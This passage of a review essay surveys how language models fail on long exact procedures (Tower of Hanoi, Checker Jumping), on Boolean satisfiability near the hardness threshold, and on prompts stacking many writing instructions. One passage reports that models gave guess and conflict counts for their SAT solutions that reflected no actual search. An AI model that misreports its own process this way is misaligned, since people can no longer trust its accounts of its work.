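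Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, also argue that errors become more frequent as a trace gets longer, but they describe this as a limit on how well a transformer can keep track of a changing state. They assume that the chance of an error at step d is

ε(d) = ε₀ + γd/L,

where ε₀ is the error rate at the start, γ is the rate at which attention weakens and L is the number of steps over which the model can still make good use of its earlier text. The chance of completing d steps without an error is then at most about

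exp(−ε₀d − γd²/(2L)).

The "deterministic horizon" is the depth at which accuracy falls to 50%. For GPT-4o, Guo and colleagues use ε₀ = 0.02, γ = 0.15 and L = 150. With these values, the error rate starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points per step, which puts the horizon at about 22 steps. If the rate stayed at 2%, the horizon would be about 35 steps. GPT-4o could take only two steps with a 95% chance of success.

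Guo and colleagues' main test was a puzzle in which a model rearranges a row of 8, 12 or 16 items by swapping neighbours. The measured horizons of twelve models ranged from 19 steps for Qwen-2.5-7B to 31 for o3-mini, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 27 and o3 at 29. On puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps, the models solved between 17% and 42%. Encouraging them to write more raised accuracy by about one percentage point, and telling them how many swaps the shortest solution needed raised it by about six. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 shortest solutions raised its accuracy by only about one point. They take these results as evidence of a limit set by the architecture.

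Their evidence is stronger for a gradual loss of accuracy than for such a ceiling. They estimate that the attention in one layer of a model of GPT-4o's presumed size could distinguish about 2¹⸁⁸⁴²⁵ states, while a row of 16 items has only about 2⁴⁴ arrangements. They therefore attribute the limit to how well attention works at each step. In open models, attention did become more spread out as traces grew, but this accounts for only about 11% of the assumed rise in errors, and they didn't measure the rest. The training experiment covered one small model. They tested the reasoning models only at medium effort, so those models' horizons could be higher at other settings.

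Hanoi wasn't among the eight tasks, and it falls outside their range of 19 to 31 steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often made about 100 correct moves with ten disks, more than three times the longest horizon. The range therefore can't be a general limit on how many steps a model can take. It depends on the task and, according to Guo and colleagues, on the prompt. A fixed limit on written steps is also unlikely because a transformer can provably simulate a Turing machine by writing down each step, although the proof relies on idealized attention.

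### A million moves without an error

If errors build up because the text gets longer, starting afresh at every move should prevent it. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tried this on Hanoi with twenty disks. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without built-in reasoning. Their system, called MAKER, works as follows:

1. A program gives the model a general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model writes one move and the position that results.
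2. The program discards the answer if it is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format.
3. It repeats the call until one answer has three more votes than any other, then passes that answer's position to the next call.

Suppose that each call is right with probability p and that all wrong answers are the same, which is the worst case for voting. If the winner needs a lead of k votes, the right answer wins with probability

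pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

With p = 0.999 and a lead of one, which amounts to no voting, the chance of completing 1,048,575 moves is practically zero. With a lead of two it is about 35%, and with a lead of three about 99.9%. A less reliable model with p = 0.99 would need a lead of four for a 99% chance. The number of votes required per move grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so the extra computation stays manageable even for very long tasks.

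The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. The error rate per move barely changed with the number of disks, as preliminary tests had shown. This fits the view that much of the trouble comes from the growing text rather than the size of the puzzle. Small models without built-in reasoning were about as accurate on single moves as more expensive reasoning models.

Voting also requires that the model doesn't keep repeating the same mistake. In two runs over the same 10,000 random moves, GPT-4.1 mini got no move wrong both times. In the full run, a few moves were harder to settle, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Discarding long and badly formatted answers reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

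Much of what a solver needs came from outside the model. The researchers supplied the strategy and divided the task into single moves. An ordinary program stored the position, started each call, counted the votes and rejected suspicious answers. The researchers also chose the model and the number of votes after measuring its accuracy on moves with known answers. The model only had to apply the given strategy to a given position, and it still needed several attempts.

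The result shows that language models can take part in very long exact procedures, but not that a model can carry one out alone in one long answer. As with T5 when it copied strings, the model and an external memory carry out the rule together, here with the help of a program that checks whether the answers agree. The Spanish replication also restarted from the current position but failed at eight disks. Unlike this study, it apparently gave the model no strategy, asked for several moves at a time and didn't use votes.

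### One hard step

The same approach works less well on Checker Jumping than on Tower of Hanoi. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested it on both puzzles with the best strategy given in the prompt. In Hanoi, the errors were spread evenly, and o4-mini's error rate stayed at or below 8% on every move with up to twelve disks. In Checker Jumping, the model handled most moves reliably but was wrong more than half of the time on a few. Voting makes an error more likely on such a move, because the most common answer is wrong. The next call then starts from a wrong position, and the system has no way to go back.

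The table gives the share of puzzles that GPT-5.2 solved at low reasoning effort. In the last column, the model looked several moves ahead.

| Checkers of each colour | Moves | Single-step calls | With voting | With lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

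With voting, GPT-5.2 solved almost every puzzle with 16 checkers of each colour but none with 15. Errors that only accumulate with length can't produce this pattern. The hard moves also differed from model to model, so they don't seem to be inherently difficult. Often the move was right but the model then miscopied the board, leaving out or adding a checker in a long row of the same colour. This problem doesn't arise in Hanoi, because every disk has its own number.

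When the single-step answers disagree, Pushkin and Abbé have the model predict eight moves at a time, starting from the current position and from the one before it. The program keeps only predictions that agree with the moves already made, and takes a vote on the next move. This helps because a move that is hard at the start of an answer can be easy in the middle of one. With 15 checkers, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right half of the time when it started with that move, 74% of the time when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two moves earlier.

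So earlier text can help a model as well as mislead it, which neither the noise model nor the deterministic horizon allows for. With 13 checkers of each colour, o4-mini's success rate rose from zero to 76%, but it used about 7 million tokens for 195 moves, compared with 1.5 million for voting alone.

The difficulty of individual steps explains the Checker Jumping results better than the Hanoi results. For Hanoi, the evidence favours the explanation that errors become more frequent as the text grows, since the same puzzle becomes solvable when each move starts from a clean prompt with a strategy. Unlike Meyerson and colleagues, Pushkin and Abbé didn't discard long or badly formatted answers, so their comparison may understate what MAKER could do on Checker Jumping.

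### Testing newer models

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the Apple approach to nine puzzles, including Hanoi, and to newer models such as GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. GPT-5.5 is the first model that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says is free of the problem. The models in this paper, like GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 in the other studies, are older than that, so their results can't settle whether he is right.

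A good score at the old sizes also wouldn't show whether the limit has disappeared or only moved higher. If errors occur at a constant rate per move, a model that makes a tenth as many errors can complete a list of moves ten times as long, which in Hanoi means only about three more disks. A model that easily solves eight disks might still fail at twelve. To distinguish a higher limit from no limit, researchers would have to test much larger puzzles, without code or outside voting. Hanoi is poorly suited to this because fifteen disks take about 330,000 tokens at Lawsen's ten tokens per move. The number of moves in Checker Jumping grows much more slowly, reaching only 960 with 30 checkers of each colour.

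## Deciding whether a logical formula can be satisfied

Tower of Hanoi has a simple rule for choosing the next move, and researchers could put that rule in the prompt. Most constraint problems have no such rule. A solver has to guess some values, work out what follows from them, and undo those guesses if they lead to a contradiction. Researchers often test this ability with Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, because programs can generate new problems of any size and check the answers. They can also translate map colouring, Sudoku and many timetabling problems into SAT.

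### Clauses, solvers and the density threshold

In SAT, every variable is either true or false. A literal is a variable or its negation, such as x₁ or "not x₁", and a clause is a list of literals, at least one of which must be true. A formula is a set of clauses, and it is satisfiable if some assignment of values, called a witness, makes every clause true. Each clause has two literals in 2-SAT and three in 3-SAT.

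Take these three clauses:

- x₁ or x₂
- not x₁ or x₂
- not x₂ or x₃

If x₂ were false, the first clause would require x₁ to be true and the second would require it to be false. So x₂ must be true, and by the third clause x₃ must be true too. If the fourth clause is "not x₁ or not x₃", the formula has a solution, in which x₁ is false and the other two variables are true. Changing one literal, so that the fourth clause is "not x₂ or not x₃", leaves the formula with no solution.

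Most modern solvers use a method called conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). On the formula without a solution, it could go like this:

1. The solver guesses that x₁ is true.
2. It looks for clauses in which every literal but one is false, because the remaining literal must then be true. The second clause makes x₂ true, and the third makes x₃ true. This step is called propagation.
3. The fourth clause is now false. The solver traces the conflict back and finds that x₂ would cause it whatever the value of x₁, so it adds "not x₂" to the formula as a new clause.
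4. It takes back its guess and propagates from the new clause. With x₂ false, the first clause makes x₁ true, which makes the second clause false. No guess is left to take back, so the formula has no solution.

The learned clause rules out every assignment in which x₂ is true, so the solver never has to try them. On large formulas, such clauses greatly shorten the search.

Both example formulas are 2-SAT, which has a faster method. A clause "a or b" means that if either is false, the other must be true, and a program can follow chains of these implications. A 2-SAT formula is unsatisfiable exactly when some variable and its negation imply each other through such chains. In the second formula, x₂ implies x₃, which implies "not x₂", while "not x₂" implies x₁, which implies x₂. Checking a formula for this takes time proportional to its length. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for 3-SAT.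 It is NP-complete, which means that such a method would also give one for every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time.

Random 3-SAT formulas vary greatly in difficulty depending on their density, the number of clauses divided by the number of variables. Each clause rules out one in eight assignments, so a random formula with n variables and m clauses has 2ⁿ(7/8)ᵐ solutions on average. This average falls below one at a density of about 5.19. Large formulas switch from almost always satisfiable to almost always unsatisfiable at a lower density, about 4.26. Between these two densities, the average stays above one because a few formulas have very many solutions. Solvers usually find a solution quickly below the 4.26 threshold and soon reach contradictions well above it. They need the most guesses near the threshold.

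### Accuracy near the threshold

Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025), in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, used this pattern to look for signs of search in language models. They tested the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 along with DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their roughly 5,000 random formulas each had at most 10 variables and 110 clauses. In one version, the prompt gave the formula as lists of numbers. In another, each variable was a dish and each clause was a person, who was satisfied if the order included a dish they liked or left out one they disliked. The model had to choose dishes that satisfied everyone or report that no such choice existed.

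The four other models did well at low and high densities, but their accuracy fell to about 10% near the threshold. R1 was more accurate near the threshold than the others were on the easy formulas. A substantial share of random formulas near the threshold have no solution, so a model that always reported none would probably have scored above 10%. The four models must therefore often have proposed true/false values that didn't satisfy the formula.

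A model that picked values more or less at random would succeed more often on formulas with many solutions. The other models did better on such formulas, while R1's accuracy stayed about the same.

Hazra and colleagues also read the models' traces for a formula with 10 variables and 30 clauses. Both R1 and GPT-4o called it unsatisfiable, but making x₇ true and the other nine variables false satisfies every clause. GPT-4o went through the clauses once, setting variables as it needed them. When it reached a clause that its earlier choices had made false, it answered that there was no solution, without changing any of those choices. R1's trace looked much more like a solver's. R1 made guesses, propagated them, and returned to an earlier guess after a conflict. But it treated a variable as still set after undoing the guess that had set it, and it stopped with several branches unexplored.

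Hazra and colleagues conclude that R1 shows signs of having learned the logic of search. R1's answers are better evidence for this than its traces, since the maze experiments showed that a model can write search-like text without valid steps. DeepSeek made R1 from V3's base model with reinforcement learning, so the large gap between R1 and V3 also suggests that this training helped. R1 was still unreliable near the threshold. It recognized satisfiable formulas accurately when it only had to say whether a formula was satisfiable, but it often failed to find the assignment. Its search was also less orderly in the menu version than in the version with lists of numbers.

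R1 was almost perfect on two easier kinds of formula, 2-SAT and Horn-SAT. On 2-SAT, the other models' accuracy dipped near the 2-SAT threshold, a density of 1. In Horn-SAT, each clause has at most one literal without a "not", so propagation alone is enough to find the answer.

The formulas were tiny by a solver's standards, since ten variables have only 1,024 possible assignments. As density rises, the formula gets longer and the number of solutions falls, while the work for a solver rises and then falls. A drop in accuracy near the threshold therefore doesn't show which of these changes affects a language model.

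### A habit of answering "satisfiable"

Zhang and colleagues, who scored models on pairs of formulas, tested 12 models on more than 2,700 3-SAT formulas, many of them much larger. Their first experiment used 1,600 formulas with 75 variables and densities from 3.5 to 5.5. Most models answered "satisfiable" at every density, so their accuracy was close to 100% at 3.5, where nearly every formula has a solution, and close to zero at 5 and above, where almost none do. Only GPT-5's answers followed the true pattern to some extent, but they shifted to "unsatisfiable" at a higher density and more gradually than they should have.

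The prompt also asked each model how many guesses and conflicts its solution had involved. A solver's count of guesses peaks sharply near the threshold, but none of the models convincingly reported this pattern. Zhang and colleagues think the numbers came from the generated text and didn't measure any search. The reported counts resemble Claude's account of carrying the 1, which described a standard method that the model hadn't used.

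For the paired test, the researchers chose unsatisfiable formulas with densities between 3.5 and 4.0. Most large formulas at these densities have a solution, so a guess based on density alone would be wrong. The researchers then made each formula satisfiable by reversing or replacing one literal or deleting one clause. The two example formulas above are one such pair. Each problem size had 70 pairs, and a model got credit only if it judged both formulas in a pair correctly.

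Paired scores were close to 100% with five or ten variables, but with 25 variables most models scored below 20%, even though their ordinary accuracy was around 50%. Random guessing would earn a paired score of 25%, so these models must have given the same answer to both formulas in most pairs.

GPT-5 scored 79% on formulas with 25 variables and 35% on formulas with 50. The 35% score is hard to interpret because only about 20% of those runs finished within the time limit. It must exclude unfinished runs, since it is higher than the share that finished. Counting those runs as failures would lower the score considerably, but a longer time limit might have turned some into correct answers.

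If a model is right on a share s of the satisfiable formulas and a share u of the unsatisfiable ones, its paired score must lie between s + u − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of s and u, so it can be well below the model's accuracy. In a smaller test on graph colouring, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 77% and a paired score of 60%. The other reported measures imply that s was about 0.76 and u about 0.79. Their product is 0.60, so the paired score was about what we would expect if errors on the two members of a pair were independent. GPT-5 did much better than chance on single problems but showed no special ability to detect what the edit had changed.

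Models with higher paired scores also tended to produce more valid witnesses (assignments that satisfy the formula), which suggests that the score measures more than a lucky balance of yes and no answers. But only satisfiable formulas have a witness to check. A model that correctly answers "unsatisfiable" may have ruled out every assignment or may have guessed.

The results were much better on 2-SAT. GPT-5 kept high paired scores up to 50 variables, the largest size in that test. DeepSeek's reasoning model did well overall but less consistently, with a dip at 25 variables. Claude Opus 4 failed on almost every pair with more than 10 variables, mostly because it called the unsatisfiable formulas satisfiable. The two reasoning models could therefore handle 50 variables. The extra search in 3-SAT better explains why they did worse there, although a 3-SAT formula of the same size also has more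 and longer clauses.

### Formulas that are hard for solvers

*Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (Verma, 2026) tested whether reasoning models fail most on the 3-SAT formulas that require the most work from a solver, as one might expect if search causes their failures. The test used formulas that have nearly the same density but require very different amounts of solver work.

These formulas, named after the mathematician Grigori Tseitin, are built from graphs. Each edge is a variable, and the number of true edges at each vertex must be odd or even, depending on the vertex. Verma required an odd count at an odd number of vertices, so no solution exists. The counts would have to add up to an odd total, but the total is always even because each true edge is counted twice, once at each end.

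A person who recognizes the structure can reject the formula with this argument. A CDCL solver works clause by clause and has to find a longer proof. The length of that proof grows polynomially with the size of the graph on a ladder-shaped graph, but exponentially on an expander, a graph so well connected that no large part is nearly separate from the rest. Both kinds of formula have a density of about 2.67 and at most three literals per clause. With about 60 variables, the solver Glucose had, on average, 51 times as many conflicts on the expander formulas as on the ladder formulas. The expander formulas were also harder for five other solvers at the larger sizes.

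Verma gave three models without built-in reasoning smaller formulas of both kinds, along with random formulas for comparison. The models only had to answer "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable".

| Formulas | Correct answer | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, density about 3 | Satisfiable | 92% | 100% | 38% |
| Random, density about 6 | Unsatisfiable | 27% | 0% | 2% |
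| Ladder, easier for solvers | Unsatisfiable | 38% | 22% | 47% |
| Expander, harder for solvers | Unsatisfiable | 18% | 53% | 30% |

Before rounding, accuracy on the ladder formulas was 20 points higher than on the expander formulas for Llama 3.3, 32 points lower for Llama 4, and 17 points higher for Mistral. The average difference was 1.7 points, which is well within chance. Random formulas with a density of 6 were the easiest unsatisfiable ones for Glucose, but the models mostly got them wrong. (Mistral's scores are low partly because it gave no verdict on many formulas, including 58% of the satisfiable ones, and Verma counted these as errors.)

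Verma infers that difficulty for a solver doesn't carry over to language models. The evidence is narrower than the 51-fold difference suggests. The models received formulas with 12 to 30 variables. The difference for Glucose was only about 3.5-fold at 12 to 24 variables, and it exceeded tenfold only at 36 or more. The models also had little success with either ladder or expander formulas. These formulas are all unsatisfiable, so accuracy here is just the share that a model called unsatisfiable. Llama 4 called almost every random formula satisfiable, whether it was or not, which suggests that it wasn't solving them. If a model classifies formulas by their appearance, the extra effort a solver needs can't affect the model's accuracy.

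Tao Jiang and Shaowei Cai had earlier found that language models' accuracy differed substantially between Tseitin formulas from different graphs. Verma points out that those formulas also differed in length and number of variables. Neither study establishes whether solver effort matters for a model that can solve most of the formulas.

Reasoning models might show the difference in how much they write. Verma tested this with Nemotron 3 Ultra, an Nvidia model. With a limit of about 16,000 tokens, it wrote a median of 9,998 tokens on the ladder formulas and 8,385 on the expander formulas. With twice the limit and larger formulas, the order reversed, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Under the lower limit, it ran out of tokens on all 28 of the dense random formulas for which it gave a verdict, and got 3.6% of that group right. Glucose needs little work on these formulas,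 but they have 2.25 times as many clauses per variable as the expander formulas, so a model has much more text to go through.

### The same formula in another order

Verma's second experiment used five formulas based on the pigeonhole principle, with three to seven holes and one more pigeon than holes. Verma made 15 versions of each formula by renaming the variables and shuffling the clauses and the literals within them. These changes don't affect whether a solution exists or the length of the shortest proof using the kind of steps a solver takes.

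Llama 3.3 correctly called all five original formulas unsatisfiable but got only 6.7% of the shuffled versions right, a drop of 93 percentage points. Llama 4 got none of the originals and 6.7% of the shuffled versions right, so its accuracy could not have dropped.

Pigeonhole formulas are a standard textbook example, so Llama 3.3 may have recognized them in their usual order. To test this, Verma made satisfiable formulas that resemble them. Llama 3.3 called 19% of these unsatisfiable, compared with 2% of random satisfiable formulas of the same size and density. The resemblance evidently had some influence, but far too little to explain the 100% score on the originals. The experiment shows that order and names can matter a great deal, but it used only five original formulas and two models, too few to establish how often they do.

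Zhang and colleagues' results seem to suggest the opposite. They converted their paired formulas into two other problems, each of which had a solution exactly when the original formula did, and compared the models' answers. One was vertex cover, the problem of deciding whether k vertices are enough to touch every edge of a graph. The other was packing, the problem of deciding whether a set of objects fits into a three-dimensional space. According to the paper's summary, for most models the answers agreed on more than 80% of problems. Pooled over all models, they agreed on 75.3% for vertex cover and 80.2% for packing. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign of stable decision rules.

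Models that usually answer yes would give matching answers about this often without solving anything. If a model says yes to 90% of problems in both forms, independently of their content, its answers match in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases. A yes rate of about 85% is enough for 75% agreement. Some models in the study may have given matching answers for better reasons, but the pooled figures can't show whether they did.

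The same habit helps reconcile the two studies. Llama 4 changed few answers when Verma shuffled the formulas because it called almost all of them satisfiable in any order. Llama 3.3 had been right about formulas in a familiar form, and it lost that advantage when the form changed. Zhang and colleagues started from random formulas, which had no familiar form to begin with. Stable answers are therefore good evidence of reasoning only when they are correct on both members of a pair.

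By that standard, GPT-5 was far from consistent. With 25 variables, its paired score was 79% on formulas but only about 27% on vertex cover. Across all models, when the answers to a formula and its graph version differed, the formula answer was correct 73% of the time. Unfamiliar wording may not be the cause, because the graph version is also much larger. In the textbook construction, a formula with 25 variables and 100 clauses becomes a graph with 350 vertices. For packing, neither form had a clear advantage when answers differed (53% to 47%).

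### Familiar wording and harder optimization problems

*A Knapsack by Any Other Name* (2025) tests the effect of wording more directly by presenting the same NP-hard optimization problems in several ways. One of these problems is graph colouring, where the task is to give neighbours different colours while using as few colours as possible. The study compared textbook versions with versions set in everyday situations, and with "inverted" versions, in which a small change to the statement greatly changes the solution. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3-32B found the best solution much more often in the textbook versions, and the gap frequently exceeded 20 percentage points. Reasoning models also did worse when the presentation changed.

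The everyday versions are good evidence that familiar wording helps, because the underlying problem stays the same. The inverted versions test something different, closer to Zhang and colleagues' edited formulas, because a model has to detect a changed condition. Neither result shows that the models had memorized particular answers. Textbook wording may also make it easier to identify the variables and constraints, which a model has to do before it can search. R1's less orderly search in the menu problems fits this explanation.

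*Can Large Language Models Reason and Optimize Under Constraints?* (Bernier, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2026) tests models on a practical problem with numerical constraints. A model had to set the generator outputs and voltages in a power grid, keeping them within limits and balancing the power flowing into and out of every point. Open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters met about 55% to 60% of the constraints, whether or not they were reasoning models.

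This average combines very different results for limits and for power balance. In a grid with 14 connection points, a small reasoning model met all the generator limits and 98.7% of the voltage limits, but only 7.5% of the power-balance constraints. A limit applies to one number at a time, so a model can meet it by choosing a typical value. The balance at one point depends on the voltages at its neighbours, so changing one value to fix it can upset the balance elsewhere. After Bernier and colleagues trained the model with reinforcement learning that rewarded the share of constraints it met, its score on the balance constraints in this grid fell slightly, to 6.25%. Proposed settings that meet 60% of the constraints on average may therefore be physically impossible. The models also had to do difficult arithmetic without tools.

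### The refuted hypothesis

Until October 2026, most theorists expected any exact method for 3-SAT to take exponential time. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps on formulas with n variables. The fastest algorithm known before October took about 1.307ⁿ steps, or roughly 400 billion for 100 variables.

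OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the hypothesis that month with algorithms found by AI. According to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm on 16 October, writing 14 million tokens with no human input. Both companies also produced proofs that the Lean proof checker can verify. The running time of OpenAI's algorithm, as given in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow, is a polynomial in the formula's length times

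2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))).

The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so for any positive constant c, the exponent falls below cn once n is large enough. But the fraction shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, and ignoring the constant hidden in the O, it is about 0.97 for a million variables and about 0.66 for 2¹⁰⁰ variables.

OpenAI's algorithm has no practical effect for now. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it tries every assignment unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat CDCL solvers.

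The algorithm also doesn't extend to every NP problem. Computational Complexity explains that the algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables. Theorists had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard. Those arguments have lost their support, although their conclusions may still be true.

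P versus NP remains open. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI proved that VP ≠ VNP, a version of P ≠ NP about computing polynomials by addition and multiplication. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that theorists have regarded this problem since the 1970s as a "warmup" for proving P ≠ NP. The proof doesn't settle whether 3-SAT has a polynomial-time algorithm.

For a model that solves formulas in text, the October refutation changes only what might be possible in theory. A transformer that writes polynomially many tokens can solve exactly the problems in P, so if P ≠ NP, no model can settle every 3-SAT formula with a trace of polynomial length. The refutation doesn't affect this limit, but it removes a reason to think that the traces must grow exponentially with the number of variables. On any real formula, a model that followed OpenAI's algorithm would just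 be writing out an exhaustive search.

The hypothesis also did not explain the failures in these experiments. It concerned what happens as formulas grow without limit, but the models failed on formulas with 10, 25 or 50 variables. In Zhang and colleagues' study, MiniSat, a solver from 2003, supplied the correct answers for formulas with up to 140 variables. With ten variables and 43 clauses, close to the threshold, even trying every assignment takes at most about 44,000 clause checks, and a sensible search takes far fewer. The traces and answers show more ordinary causes, such as outdated values, unexplored branches and a bias toward one verdict.

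Like the unit distance proof, the discovery of the algorithm isn't evidence that a model can carry out a long search in text without a mistake. None of the experiments tested the strongest models of late 2026, so we don't know at what problem size those models begin to fail. Testing them would require asking for assignments as well as verdicts.

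## Writing a text that meets many instructions at once

Near the density threshold, a logical formula has few solutions, and finding one is hard. A text that meets a list of instructions is usually easier to find. Thousands of short essays have three paragraphs, no digits and the word "carbon", and a person can write one without backtracking. But the writer has to keep to every condition until the last word, and one slip can make the whole text fail.

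Vasileva built a benchmark from 36 kinds of writing instruction. A prompt with four of them might ask for a short essay about renewable energy that never uses the letter "e", has exactly three paragraphs of at least two sentences each, contains only words of one to eight letters, and includes "solar", "carbon" and "wind". In the benchmark's solvable prompts, the banned letters are less common than "e". One program discarded combinations that no text could satisfy, such as a banned letter that occurs in a required word. Fifteen models each received about 4,500 prompts with 1 to 12 instructions. Other programs ran 369,753 checks on the answers.

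Checking by program matters because language models are lenient when they judge whether a text follows a long list of instructions. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) cites an experiment by Harada and co-authors with ten instructions at a time, in which a judging model rated 65.7% of answers fully compliant and a program rated 21.3% fully compliant.

### From one instruction to twelve

With k instructions in the prompt, the average pass rate per instruction in Vasileva's benchmark is close to

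72.0% × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹.

Vasileva fitted this curve to prompts with up to eight instructions, and it predicted the rates for nine to twelve within 0.2 percentage points on average. The pass rate is about 41% with eight instructions and 29% with twelve. The joint success rate falls much faster, from 71% with one instruction to 5.7% with eight and 1.4% with twelve.

These averages combine very different models. The table shows ten of the 15.

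| Model | Pass rate, one instruction | Pass rate per instruction, eight at once | Joint success first below half at |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 80.2% | 7 instructions |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.9% | 66.3% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 30.2% | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.3% | 50.2% | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 78.1% | 53.8% | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 77.6% | 24.5% | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.8% | 12.1% | 3 |
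| Llama 4 Maverick | 65.1% | 42.7% | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.4% | 43.0% | 2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 48.4% | 14.7% | 1 |

The success rates of the other five models all fell below half at two instructions. Newer OpenAI models did better. Over all solvable prompts, GPT-5.2 met every instruction 19% of the time, GPT-5.4 Pro 23% and GPT-5.5 64%. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than these, so they may be able to meet more instructions at once.

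Vasileva explains the collapse as a simple accumulation of errors, but for the best model, GPT-5.5, that explains only a small part of it. If GPT-5.5 had kept its single-instruction pass rate of 98.4%, it would have met all eight instructions 88% of the time by the product rule. At its actual rate of 80.2%, the rule gives 17%. Most of the predicted loss therefore comes from the falling pass rate, so extra instructions make the others harder to follow, even if no particular pair conflicts.

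Vasileva also compares the limit of five or six instructions to the capacity of human working memory. But the limit depends heavily on the task, so it shouldn't be treated as a fixed capacity of language models. Kutomanov had GPT-4o mini, a much older model, replace certain words in a meaningless text, and counted each replacement rule as one instruction. The model could handle 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly, or about half as many rules when every word needed replacing. The two limits aren't directly comparable, though, because the 95% is an average over replacements, not the rate at which the model followed every rule at once.

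### How independent the failures are

According to Vasileva, failures on different instructions are nearly independent. The correlation between failures averaged 0.067 across 601 pairs of instructions, where 0 means the failures are independent and 1 means they always coincide. Yet models follow eight instructions at once far more often than the product rule predicts from the average pass rate.

Differences between models explain part of the gap. Raising each model's pass rate to the eighth power and averaging the results gives a joint success rate of about 1.5%. GPT-5.5, at 17%, accounts for three quarters of that average.

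Differences in difficulty between instructions don't raise the average success rate above what you'd expect from the overall pass rate if the instructions are drawn at random, because prompts with mostly hard instructions offset those with mostly easy ones. Suppose half of all instructions have a pass rate of 90% and half have a pass rate of 10%. A prompt with two random instructions then succeeds with a probability of 81%, 9%, 9% or 1%, depending on the draw. The average is 25%, the square of the overall pass rate of 50%. The draws in the benchmark weren't quite random, because the program rejected about 82% of combinations at eight instructions, so differences in difficulty may have had a small effect.

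The rest of the gap can be explained only if failures tend to occur together. Over eight instructions, even a weak correlation of 0.067 between every pair would raise the 1.5% to about 2.7%, under a standard model of correlated outcomes (the beta-binomial distribution).

Some models also failed most or all of the instructions in an answer together. The prompt asked them to put the final text between a pair of tags, to separate it from any reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so only 47% of the time, Kimi K2.6 67% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 73%. When the tags were missing, the program scored the entire response, including any reasoning, which can break many instructions. Over all solvable prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro met 42.1% of instructions on average and all of them in 39.4% of its answers, so its answers were close to all-or-nothing. Refusals have a similar effect, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about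 half of the solvable prompts on which they failed. The average correlation largely does not reflect such behaviour, because Vasileva took the median model's value for each pair.

The correlation also appears in models without missing tags. With five instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 had an average pass rate of 80.2%. If the passes were independent, it would have met all five 33% of the time, but it did so at least half of the time. Most pairs of instructions in a typical model can fairly be described as "nearly independent", but assuming independence is a poor way to predict joint success.

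Failures correlate most strongly when two instructions depend on the same feature of the text. For example, if a prompt asks for exactly five sentences whose first letters spell a five-letter word, a model that writes six sentences fails both instructions.

Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, found more conflict between instructions. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash up to 20 instructions drawn from a set of 22. They report that about 12% of the 216 pairs that a text could satisfy failed together significantly more often than they would if failures were independent. However, their confidence interval, 4.6% to 11.6%, excludes that estimate. One such pair was "exactly 5 bullets" and a section headed "Assumptions". The model never followed both at once.

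With 20 instructions, the average pass rate was 60% for Sonnet, 43% for Gemini and 20% for GPT-5-mini. But Anand and Chattaraj didn't remove impossible combinations. One of their instructions sets a maximum of 50 words and another a minimum of 150. A random set of 20 contains both 82% of the time, so even a perfect writer couldn't average 100%. Vasileva's prompts excluded known conflicts of this kind, which probably helps explain the weaker correlations.

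### Which instructions fail first

Relative to their initial values, pass rates fell about twice as fast for instructions about a text's structure as for instructions about particular letters or words. Models wrote the requested number of paragraphs nearly every time when that was the only instruction, but for only 40% of all solvable prompts that included it. The pass rate for starting each sentence with the last word of the previous one fell from 86% to 30%, while the rate for avoiding a given word fell only from 98% to 90%.

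Vasileva attributes the difference to how much tracking an instruction requires. The evidence is a second score that gives partial credit, so a text of 48 words gets 0.96 when the target is 50. A model with a high partial score and a low pass rate apparently understood the instruction but didn't follow it throughout. For the instruction never to use the same word twice, the average partial score was 79% and the pass rate 28%. As Vasileva added more instructions, compliance tended to fall faster for those with a larger gap between the two measures.

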